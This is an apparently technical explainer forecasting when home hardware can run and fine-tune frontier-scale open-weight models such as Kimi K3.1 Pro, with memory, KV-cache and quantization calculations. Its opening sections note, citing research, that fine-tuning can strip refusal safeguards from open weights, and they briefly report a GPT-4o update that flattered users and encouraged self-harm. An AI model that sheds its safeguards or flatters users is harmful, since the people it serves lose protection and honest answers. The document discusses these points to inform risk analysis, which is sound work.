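# Forecasting when consumer hardware can run and fine-tune frontier-scale open models

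## The question and the terms it needs

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download, run and change it. The largest of these models need far more memory than home computers have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In early December 2026, it led all open-weight models on the index used to compare releases in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The top gaming graphics card has 32 GB of memory, according to the specification in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. Even at about half a byte per number, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes, the memory of nearly fifty such cards.

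The question is when, if ever, hardware sold to individuals will be able to run and fine-tune frontier-scale open models. Running a model and fine-tuning it (training it further to change its behaviour) have different hardware requirements, so each needs its own estimate.

One reason to care is privacy. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy West Point, describes a closed model as one that people can use only through its developer's own interface, which lets the developer see who is using it for what, and restrict or withdraw it. The developer has no such control over a model running on the user's own computer. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists confidentiality among the benefits of open weights, along with wider participation by people and organisations with few resources. NVIDIA advertises its gaming cards as a way to run "fully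 private" AI on a home PC. But only people who can run the model get these benefits, and the Combating Terrorism Center's definition of an open-weight model requires that the user have enough computing power. Nearly every household lacks enough for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. A hosting company can run the model instead, but the user's text then goes to a third party again.

This question attracts a fair amount of public interest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how quickly the best AI capabilities become widely accessible, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists a finding about consumer hardware among the group's most popular short pieces.

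Safety is a second reason to forecast the gap. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. High hardware prices may limit how many people can fine-tune a very large model, but they protect its safeguards less than some people expect, because one person with access to a large machine can publish the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards already exist.

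Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The forecast therefore matters even for models that hardly anyone can run at home on release day, because they will still be in circulation when home hardware has improved.

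### Basic terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. After that, a computer needs only a file of the weights and a modest amount of code to run the model.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the computer must read from memory all the weights used to produce it. The memory's speed therefore matters as well as its size.

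Publishing a model's weights does not make it fully open. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate or study them. Open weights also come with licences, which can restrict commercial use. The licence of Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Such a condition does not affect someone running the model at home, where the obstacle is hardware.

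A graphics card does a model's arithmetic much faster than a computer's main processor, and it has its own fast memory, called VRAM. The computer also has system memory (ordinary RAM), which costs less per gigabyte but is slower, and a disk, which is slower still. Some machines, including Apple's, instead have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the graphics unit share.

When a model is too big for the VRAM, software can keep part of it in system memory or on disk and either use it there or fetch it when needed. This is called offloading, and it lets a machine handle larger models, but more slowly.

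Besides the weights, memory holds the KV cache, a record of the text the model has processed and generated so far. The cache grows with the length of the text.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model in which most of the weights are divided into many blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. As a result, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, called its active parameters. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no storage, because the next token may need different experts and the computer must keep all of them available.

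Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers have commonly used 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Rounding each weight to one of the few values that 4 bits can express shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size but loses some accuracy. The reduction is slightly smaller in practice because the storage format adds overhead. Epoch AI takes 0.54 bytes per parameter as typical of 4-bit models. SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 as already being in a 4-bit format, so home users cannot get this fourfold reduction by quantizing it themselves.

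Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples of the behaviour the trainer wants. It can teach a model to use the vocabulary of a trade, write in a newspaper's house style, or stop refusing requests.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training needs extra memory for every weight it changes, so training only an adapter saves a lot of memory, but the computer still has to run the whole original model during training.

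A safeguard is anything built into a model to make it refuse dangerous requests or leave it unable to help with them. Developers can train a model to refuse, or filter its training data to keep it from learning, for example, the riskier parts of biology. Many companies also place filters around a model to screen its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues treat these filters separately because a user who has the weights can switch them off.

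### Which model

The question "When will a home computer run a frontier-scale open model?" cannot be answered until its terms are made precise. A frontier-scale open model is an open-weight model about as large as the largest published at the time, and consumer hardware is a computer or graphics card sold to individuals. Both definitions are loose enough that two forecasters who agree on every trend can still reach very different dates by interpreting them differently.

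The choice of model matters most. The fixed-model question is about one model that exists today, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because that model doesn't change, more memory in home machines and better compression both make it easier to run and fine-tune at home. People worried about a particular release and what someone may eventually do with it need this version of the question.

In the moving-frontier question, the target is the largest open model available at the same date as the hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1, a leading open model of July 2024, had 405 billion parameters. Two years later, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Kimi K3 became the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion. The memory on NVIDIA's top gaming card grew from 24 GB to 32 GB from one generation to the next. For consumer hardware to catch up, its memory has to grow faster than the models do, and the answer could be "never".

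The fixed-capability question concerns any open model that performs as well as today's best, regardless of its number of parameters. Epoch AI's study is the clearest worked example. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best scores over time for open models that fit on a single top gaming card and another for the best models of any kind, then measured the average distance between the two. The small models trailed by roughly six to twelve months. The data end in August 2025, more than a year ago, and the newest frontier model included is GPT-5.

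The same data show how much the answer to this version of the question can differ from the answer to the fixed-model version. Epoch lists the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, with a score of 31% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In April 2024 Microsoft published Phi-3 Medium, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 33%. So within a year a gaming card could hold a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on that test, although nobody has ever been able to run GPT-4 itself at home, because OpenAI never published the weights.

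That result depends on the test. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, Phi-3 Medium scored 1,201 points, well below that version of GPT-4 at 1,275. The first small model in Epoch's list to pass it there was Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, in June 2024. Across the whole study, the average lag was 6.3 months on one composite index and 12.4 months on LM Arena. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. If so, the lag in everyday use would be somewhat longer. A forecaster who picks the fixed-capability question therefore has to name the test too.

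"Today's best" also needs a definition. In Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index where the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. That gap measures how far open models of any size trail closed ones. It is not the lag for home users, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large to fit on a gaming card.

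### Which hardware

"Consumer hardware" covers machines that have little in common. Published estimates usually assume one gaming card, which is the most restrictive option for a large model. At the expensive end, an enthusiast can build a desktop with several cards or with hundreds of gigabytes of system memory. A unified-memory machine is somewhere between the two in convenience and can hold far more than a gaming card; Apple has sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB. The term also covers the computer that a typical gamer owns. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32 GB GPU Unleashed For $1999 US* lists 16 GB each for the next cards down, the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti, and only 12 GB for the RTX 5070, so a result that holds for the 32 GB flagship can fail on the card just below it.

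Naming a card does not fix its price either. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and Epoch AI described it as costing under $2,500. By September 2026 the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Later the card disappeared from NVIDIA's own store, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* put its price on Amazon at $8,500. If a forecaster had written in 2025 that a home user could run a certain model on this card for $3,000, the claim would have been true then but false a year later, even though neither the card nor the model had changed.

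A forecast has to specify a price ceiling, such as "one machine that costs at most $3,000 on the day of purchase", or a share of users, such as "half of all PC gamers". These measures can diverge because a price ceiling depends on what shops sell, while a share of users depends on what people already own, and most people keep a computer for years after something better comes out.

### What counts as running

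A computer can produce correct output from a model and still be useless for running it, most obviously because it is too slow. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and Epoch AI notes that their output can average 20,000 tokens. At ten tokens per second, that takes about 33 minutes. At one token per second, it takes five and a half hours, which might do for an overnight job but is far too slow for conversation. If speed is ignored, a laptop with a fast disk can usually be said to "run" a very large model.

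Longer text leaves less memory for a model's weights, because the KV cache grows with the text and uses the same memory. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 tokens, with a cache of about 6.6 GiB (a gibibyte, GiB, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte), and found that an RTX 5090 could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. At 20,000 tokens, the cache would grow to about 15 GiB, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters if the other assumptions stayed the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro can work with around a million tokens, so a machine that ran it with room for 8,000 would support less than a hundredth of that length.

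Loss of quality is harder to see from outside. Heavier quantization makes almost any model smaller, but at some point the compressed model no longer performs like the one the developer released. A careful forecast limits this loss, for instance by requiring the compressed model to keep nearly all of the original's score on a named test.

Epoch AI was strict on the first of these points, counting only models whose 4-bit weights fit entirely in VRAM. This rules out the slow methods, but Epoch AI judged that accepting offloading or more extreme compression would shrink its measured lag only modestly. It says the rule also disadvantages mixture-of-experts models. Such a model must fit all its experts in VRAM, even though it uses only a few at a time, and it tends to do worse than an ordinary model of the same total size. If offloading is allowed, the design is an advantage, because the computer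 needs only the active part of the model for each token. The largest open model is a mixture of experts, so the rule can decide whether a given desktop qualifies.

### What counts as fine-tuning

"Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro at home" can mean training an adapter or training all the model's weights. Training an adapter is much cheaper and is enough for many purposes. Training all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training program stores additional numbers for every weight it changes.

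The amount of fine-tuning needed also depends on its purpose. A few hundred examples might be enough to change a model's tone, while teaching it a new skill can take much more data and time. A machine with enough memory for one training step may need months to complete a useful number of them. For the question about safeguards, the relevant standard is the amount of training that removes the safeguard, which differs between a model that was trained to refuse and one that never had the knowledge.

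### Versions of the question

With the choices made, the conditions for a yes look quite different from one version to the next.

| Version | Example | What would have to change for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, one gaming card | Kimi K3.1 Pro entirely in VRAM | Card makers would have to fit far more memory, or someone would have to compress the weights to under a tenth of a bit each |
| Fixed model, costly desktop | Kimi K3.1 Pro with offloading, at a stated price and speed | Large amounts of memory would have to get cheaper, or offloading faster |
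| Moving frontier | The largest open model of the day on a machine of the same date | Consumer memory would have to outgrow the models for long enough to catch up, or developers would have to stop publishing larger ones |
| Fixed capability, one gaming card | Any open model that equals today's best on a named test | Developers would have to get that performance out of a much smaller model; the card could stay as it is |
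| Fixed capability, typical gamer's PC | The same, for half of all PC gamers | The model would have to be smaller still, or ordinary buyers would have to replace their machines |
| Adapter fine-tuning | An adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro | The machine would have to run the model with memory to spare for training, and fast enough to finish |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | The machine would need several times the memory for running the model, or trainers would need methods that store much less per weight |

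Some of these answers constrain each other if the hardware and the standard for running stay the same. A machine that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro is running a model as capable as today's best open one, so the fixed-capability answer turns to yes no later than the fixed-model answer. That order is not guaranteed if the target is today's best closed model. The moving-frontier answer turns to yes last, as long as the largest open models do not shrink or become much easier to run for their size, because a machine that can run the largest open model of its own day can then also run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

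## Calculating the memory needed to run a model

Every version of the question depends on how much memory a model takes up. For running a model, Epoch AI adds up three terms:

memory = weights + KV cache + runtime overhead

The weights term is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 30 billion parameters take up 60 GB. 4-bit formats typically use 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the same parameters take up about 16 GB. This term stays the same however long the text is.

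The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design as well as the length of the text. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens, assuming one byte for each stored number and a model about as deep and wide as Meta's Llama models.

Runtime overhead is the memory the software itself occupies. Epoch AI allowed about 2 GiB for the working state of CUDA (NVIDIA's system for running calculations on its graphics cards), the unusable gaps that build up between blocks of memory, and other small needs.

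NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Essentials for AI Performance* gives a cruder rule, which multiplies the number of parameters by the bytes per parameter and doubles the result. By this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 28 GB. The doubling is meant to cover "optimizer states and other overhead", but only training needs optimizer states. The rule also ignores the length of the text, so it can greatly overestimate the memory needed for a huge model and underestimate it for a small model with a long document.

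### The largest model that fits on a gaming card

Manufacturers advertise memory in GB, while software often reports it in GiB. A gibibyte is 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.074 GB, so dividing a figure in GB by 1.074 converts it to GiB.

Epoch AI used the formula to find the largest 4-bit model that fits on each of NVIDIA's last two top gaming cards. It subtracted the cache and overhead from each card's memory, then divided the remainder by 0.54 bytes per parameter.

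| Step | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised memory | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| The same in GiB | 22.4 GiB | 29.8 GiB |
| Subtract the cache for 8,000 tokens | 6.6 GiB | 6.6 GiB |
| Subtract the overhead | 2.0 GiB | 2.0 GiB |
| Left for weights | 13.8 GiB (14.8 billion bytes) | 21.2 GiB (22.8 billion bytes) |
| Divide by 0.54 bytes per parameter | 27 billion parameters | 42 billion parameters |
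| Ceiling that Epoch AI states | about 27 billion | about 40 billion |

The stated ceiling for the RTX 5090 is slightly lower than the inputs imply, because a 40-billion-parameter model would leave about 1 GiB of the card free. The conversion to GiB may also understate the card's memory. Memory chips usually come in binary sizes, so a card sold as 32 GB typically has close to 32 GiB, enough for another four billion parameters. A forecast should not depend on differences this small.

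The RTX 5090 has a third more memory than the RTX 4090, but its calculated maximum model size is about 50% larger. The cache and overhead use 8.6 GiB on either card, so all the extra memory is available for weights. Each extra GiB holds about two billion parameters at 4 bits.

### From 30 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion

Under the same assumptions, a 4-bit model with 30 billion parameters needs 15.1 GiB for its weights and 23.7 GiB in total. It fits easily on an RTX 5090 but not quite on an RTX 4090, where a shorter text or a more compact cache would make it fit.

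DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes up 155 GiB (about 166 GB) as stored, according to *TIDEWAY* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running such models on home PCs. That is more than five times the memory of the RTX 5090 in the paper's test machine. When a model's stored size is known, it is a better guide to the memory needed than multiplying the parameter count by the bytes per parameter.

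Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 0.54 bytes each, they take up about 1.51 TB. The weights alone would fill 47 RTX 5090 cards, which have 32 GB each, and a small part of a 48th.

The published files provide a check. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 TB, which is 0.557 bytes per parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, so its files should be similar in size if they use the same storage format. At 1.56 TB, the weights would need 49 cards. At $5,000 each, roughly the lowest American price in September 2026, those cards would cost about $245,000, not including the machines to put them in. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use.

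### Why a mixture of experts must store all its weights

A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts available because the next token may need different ones, and even a short text uses most of them. If Kimi K3's router picked its 16 experts per layer at random, the share of the 896 still unused after *n* tokens would be (1 − 16/896)ⁿ. About 84% of the experts would have been used after 100 tokens, and 99% after 256. Real routers do not pick at random, and a text on a single subject may use some experts more than others. But developers train routers to spread tokens across the experts, and Wang and colleagues report that a long prompt activates nearly every expert in every layer.

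Offloading changes where the experts are kept, but the computer still has to store the full 1.5 TB somewhere.

### How the KV cache grows

An ordinary attention layer relates each token in a text to earlier ones. For every token, it calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information they take from it. The computer keeps the keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for the whole text each time it adds a token.

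Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of this record in bytes:

KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value that each token has. Heads are units within a layer that work in parallel, each making its own comparison between tokens. "KV heads" is the number of separate sets of keys and values, and the head size is the length of the list of numbers that makes up each key or value.

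Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the KV cache. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 42 GB of cache, more than the memory of an RTX 5090.

Even much shorter texts reduce the size of the model a gaming card can run. With the 15 GiB cache that Epoch AI gives for 20,000 tokens, an RTX 4090 has only 5.4 GiB left for weights, so the largest model it can run drops from 27 billion parameters to about 11 billion.

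Software can waste cache memory too. Singh cites server measurements in which programs that reserved cache memory in advance left 60–80% of it unused. Allocating memory in small blocks as the text grows cuts the waste to under 4%.

### How newer designs shrink the cache

Developers have reduced nearly every factor in the formula. Grouped-query attention, for example, has several heads share a set of keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 64 heads but only 8 such sets, while each of the 40 heads in the older Llama-2-13B has its own. Llama-3-70B therefore stores less than half as much per token, even though it is about five times as large.

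Multi-head latent attention (MLA) goes further by storing one compressed list per layer for each token instead of the full keys and values. In DeepSeek-V2, that list has 576 numbers. The cache still grows in proportion to the text's length, but much more slowly.

With linear attention, memory use in most layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on another model, describes Kimi Delta Attention, the version that Kimi K3 uses. Each such layer compresses the history of the text into a state of fixed size. For each new token, the layer retrieves what the state already holds for that token's key and writes in only the difference between that and the new value. Old information gradually fades. The fixed state cannot preserve every detail of a long text, so developers keep full attention in roughly every fourth layer. vLLM's *Kimi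 K3 Is Here* (2026) credits these full-attention layers with preserving exact recall.

The table compares these designs, assuming the cache uses 16 bits per number. The figures for the two models with fixed-size states come from *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), and the last column includes those states.

| Model | Attention design | Added per token | Cache for 20,000 tokens |
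|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Separate keys and values for every head | 819,200 bytes | 15.3 GiB |
| Llama-3-70B | Grouped-query | 327,680 bytes | 6.1 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Latent | 69,120 bytes | 1.3 GiB |
| Qwen3.5/3.8 27B | Grouped-query in 16 of 64 layers, fixed-size state in the rest | 65,536 bytes | 1.4 GiB |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | Latent in 7 of 27 layers, fixed-size state in the rest | 8,064 bytes | 0.2 GiB |

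Storing each number with fewer bits also shrinks the cache. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves it, and going to 4 halves it again. Singh finds that with simple methods, quality falls faster below 4 bits.

With these savings, the published ceiling of 40 billion parameters for gaming cards is more likely to be too low than too high for models with the newer designs. Epoch AI considers its ceilings somewhat high for long texts, although it notes that the cache can be shrunk. Its estimate of 15 GiB for 20,000 tokens is close to what the oldest design in the table needs. With the Qwen model's 1.4 GiB cache, an RTX 5090 would have room for about 52 billion parameters at that length, roughly twice as many as with the 15 GiB cache.

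The cache adds little to the memory that the largest models need. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a fixed-size state. SGLang, a project that develops software for running models, cites about 27 KB per token for the other 24. That comes to about 29 GB at the model's limit of about a million tokens, which would nearly fill an RTX 5090 but is less than 2% of the size of the weights. If all 93 layers stored full keys and values for each of their 96 heads, the cache would be about 165 times as large and take up three times as much memory as the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro can save still more, because vLLM supports storing its cache at 8 or 4 bits, but even removing the cache entirely would barely bring the model closer to fitting on a gaming card.

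### Common errors

The most serious mistake is to count active parameters instead of total parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 27 times as much memory as its 104 billion active parameters alone, which need 56 GB at 4 bits and would fit on two RTX 5090 cards. Model names can add to the confusion. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, "35B" is the total and "A3B" the active count, in billions. Its weights need about 19 GB at 4 bits, whereas counting only the active parameters would give 1.6 GB.

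Another mistake is to assume that a 4-bit model takes exactly half a byte per parameter. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site IT Home, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 1.4 TB on that basis. The Kimi K3 files are 160 GB larger than that, which equals the memory of five RTX 5090 cards. Part of the excess comes from the format, which needs a shared scaling factor for each group of 32 weights. The rest is there because Moonshot AI left some parts of the model at higher precision, including the attention layers and the experts that every token uses.

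Testing a model only on a short question can also be misleading, because the cache grows with each token. Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, has about 4.4 GB of weights at 4 bits, so with 2 GiB of overhead it fits on an 8 GB card when the prompt is short. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, each token adds 147,456 bytes to the model's cache at 16 bits. With 20,000 tokens the total reaches about 9.5 GB, too much for the card, and at around 30,000 tokens the cache is as large as the weights.

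## How far a model's weights can be compressed

Quantization lowers the bytes per parameter, the only factor in the weights term of the memory formula that users can change themselves. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, reducing the average weight by one bit saves 350 GB. How many bits users can remove depends on how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

### How rounding works

A quantization program splits the weights into small blocks. For each block, it picks a scale, a number that stretches or shrinks a fixed set of levels to cover the block's weights. It then replaces each weight with the nearest scaled level. The file stores a short code for each weight's level and one scale for the block. When the computer needs a weight, it multiplies the level by the scale to approximate the original.

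*QATFactory* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) sets out the rules of several common formats. MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3's weights, puts 32 weights in a block and allows the levels 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block has a scale, which must be a power of two. The table below shows the calculation for six weights from an invented block whose largest weight is 0.090. Dividing that weight by a scale of 1/64 (0.015625) gives 5.76, just below the top level of 6.

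| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Nearest level | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.0938 |
| −0.052 | −3.33 | −3 | −0.0469 |
| 0.031 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.0313 |
| −0.022 | −1.41 | −1.5 | −0.0234 |
| 0.013 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.0156 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

One unusually large weight can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the first weight were 0.72 instead of 0.090, the scale would be eight times as large, and four of the other five weights would round to zero. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, identifies such outliers as the main obstacle at 4 bits. With smaller blocks, each outlier affects fewer weights, but more scales are needed.

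The scales add to a format's nominal 4 bits per weight. In MXFP4, 32 four-bit codes plus an 8-bit scale make 136 bits, or 4.25 per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4, which has blocks of 16, takes 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K, a format from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, also takes 4.5. Whole files usually average a little more because some parts are kept at higher precision. The documentation for llama.cpp's compression tool, *quantize*, lists 4.67 and 4.89 bits per weight for two 4-bit versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

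The names of more heavily compressed versions are less accurate. The same documentation lists 4.0 bits per weight for a version whose name suggests 3, and 3.16 for one whose name suggests 2.

Rounding error grows quickly once only a few bits are left. If the weights in a block are rounded to evenly spaced levels from −*a* to *a*, where *a* is the block's largest weight, *b* bits give a gap of 2*a*/(2ᵇ − 1) between neighbouring levels. That gap is 0.8% of the largest weight at 8 bits, 13% at 4 bits, 29% at 3 and 67% at 2. Most weights are much smaller than the largest in their block, so at 2 bits the rounding error can be as big as the weight.

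### Rounding a finished model or training it for low precision

According to *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), current methods for rounding weights after training typically need one graphics processor and a small set of sample text to compress a model with billions of parameters. Two early methods, GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023), made 4-bit models popular. GPTQ picks roundings that keep each layer's output close to the original, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most on the sample text.

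Newer number formats preserve much of the accuracy that once required methods such as GPTQ and AWQ. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.7% on four tests at 16 bits. With its weights in NVFP4, it scored 77.4% with either plain rounding or AWQ, and 77.3% with GPTQ. In MXFP4, which has larger blocks and coarser scales, plain rounding gave 75.4%. GPTQ raised that by a point, while AWQ slightly lowered it. Many research methods now first rotate the weights mathematically, which spreads outliers across a block before rounding.

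A developer can do better by training with the rounding in place (quantization-aware training). DeepSeek did this for the experts in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The training program keeps a precise copy of every expert weight but uses a version rounded to 4 bits in each calculation. It then works out how the weights should change, as if the rounding had not happened, and applies the change to the precise copy. Over many steps, this produces weights that still work after rounding.

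Xu and colleagues trained compressed models to imitate their originals and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. With 16-bit weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B averaged 69.9% on two hard tests, one in science and one in competition mathematics. Rounding its weights to Q4_K cut the average to 57.6%, and training raised it to 64.6%. Most of their runs used eight H100 data-centre processors, and the largest model, with 230 billion parameters, needed 32. Home users can't train a frontier-scale model this way, but they can download the compressed model if someone else trains it.

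*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024), a well-known earlier paper, suggested that low precision would get harder to use as models improved. It fitted formulas to 465 training runs of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that rounding a model's weights after training does more damage the more text the model was trained on. It put the most efficient precision for training at around 7 or 8 bits.

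Later work has had better results with 4 bits. Xu and colleagues cite demonstrations of large-scale pretraining in NVFP4 and MXFP4. The effect of extra training text is less clear. In *LiftQuant* (2026), one 3-bit method lowered the score of Llama 2 7B by 1.1 points and that of Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points, although Meta trained the newer model on more than seven times as much text. The large drop for Qwen3.5-9B better fits the prediction that models trained on more text lose more when compressed, but the harder tests may explain the drop.

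### Models published at 4 bits

Several of the most important open models of the past 16 months were released with 4-bit weights. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, as a model in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Moonshot AI's official release of Kimi K2.6 also has 4-bit weights, according to the page for *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, a converted version. DeepSeek's V4 Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4 Pro (1.57 trillion) store their expert weights in MXFP4. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training for Kimi K3.

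The published scores for these models already include any loss from 4-bit rounding. A home user with room for the file gets the same model the developer tested.

DeepSeek's V4 models gain nothing from ordinary 4-bit quantization. The experts make up 96% of V4 Flash and already take only 4.25 bits per weight, according to Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*. Converting V4 Pro to llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format would increase its size from 813 GiB, at 4.33 bits per weight, to 886 GiB, according to 6block's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF*, a community release of smaller versions. An 8-bit version would take 1,557 GiB and recover none of the lost precision.

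### Measured losses down to 3 bits

Two studies tested a range of llama.cpp formats. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's scores on five tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge on DeepSeek's V3 and R1, mixture-of-experts models with 671 billion parameters each. The table gives average scores in percent, with the actual bits per weight in brackets.

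| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5 (16) | 75.5 (8) | 85.8 (8) |
| 8-bit | 69.4 (8.5) | same as original | same as original |
| 4-bit | 69.2 (4.9) | 75.8 (4.8) | 85.2 (4.8) |
| 3-bit | 68.1 (4.0) | 75.1 (3.8) | 84.3 (3.8) |
| 2-bit | not tested | 68.7 (2.9) | 85.0 (2.7, mixed precision) |

Compressing a model's weights to 8 bits usually causes too little loss of quality to measure, although a faulty combination of model and method can ruin a particular version. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. Another 70-billion-parameter model fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Despite such failures, a forecaster can assume that good 8-bit versions exist.

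The measured loss from compressing weights to 4 bits depends on the test and the model's size. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed in Kurt's tests, while Qwen3.5-9B lost 12 points on Xu and colleagues' harder tests. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) supports caution, reporting losses of at least 3% on reasoning tasks even with the better rounding methods. That study also rounded the intermediate results of the model's calculations to 8 bits, which adds some error.

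Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when compressed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.5% on a 2024 mathematics competition in its original form and 75.4% at 4 bits, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. For MiniMax M2.7, which has 230 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found that plain rounding to NVFP4 lowered the average score from 66.9% to 66.6%, even though they also rounded the intermediate results to 4 bits. These results are more relevant to frontier-scale forecasts than the losses of a 9-billion-parameter model.

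At 3 bits, the choice of method starts to matter. The most compressed of Kurt's versions, at 3.6 bits, averaged 65.5%. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 77.6% to 68.3%, while its score on common-sense questions fell by less than a point. Zhao and colleagues also made a 3.6-bit version of R1, storing selected parts at 4 or 6 bits. It averaged 85.5%, better than the standard 3-bit version despite being smaller. *LiftQuant* again shows the effect of model size, where its 3-bit method lowered Llama 2 70B's score by only 0.5 points.

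### Around 2 bits and below

With uniform rounding, performance drops sharply below 3 bits. In *MC#* (2025), mixture-of-experts models lost 1.3–3.3% at 3 bits but almost 30% at 2 bits. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's score on the mathematics competition fell from 38.3% to 15.4% in the standard 2-bit version.

Mixed precision reduces the loss of quality by using more bits for the weights where errors do the most harm. It suits mixture-of-experts models because the sensitive parts, such as the attention layers, are small. In a model whose experts hold 96% of the weights, storing the other 4% at 8 bits instead of 2 adds only 0.24 bits to the average per weight. Mixed precision can also give some experts more bits than others.

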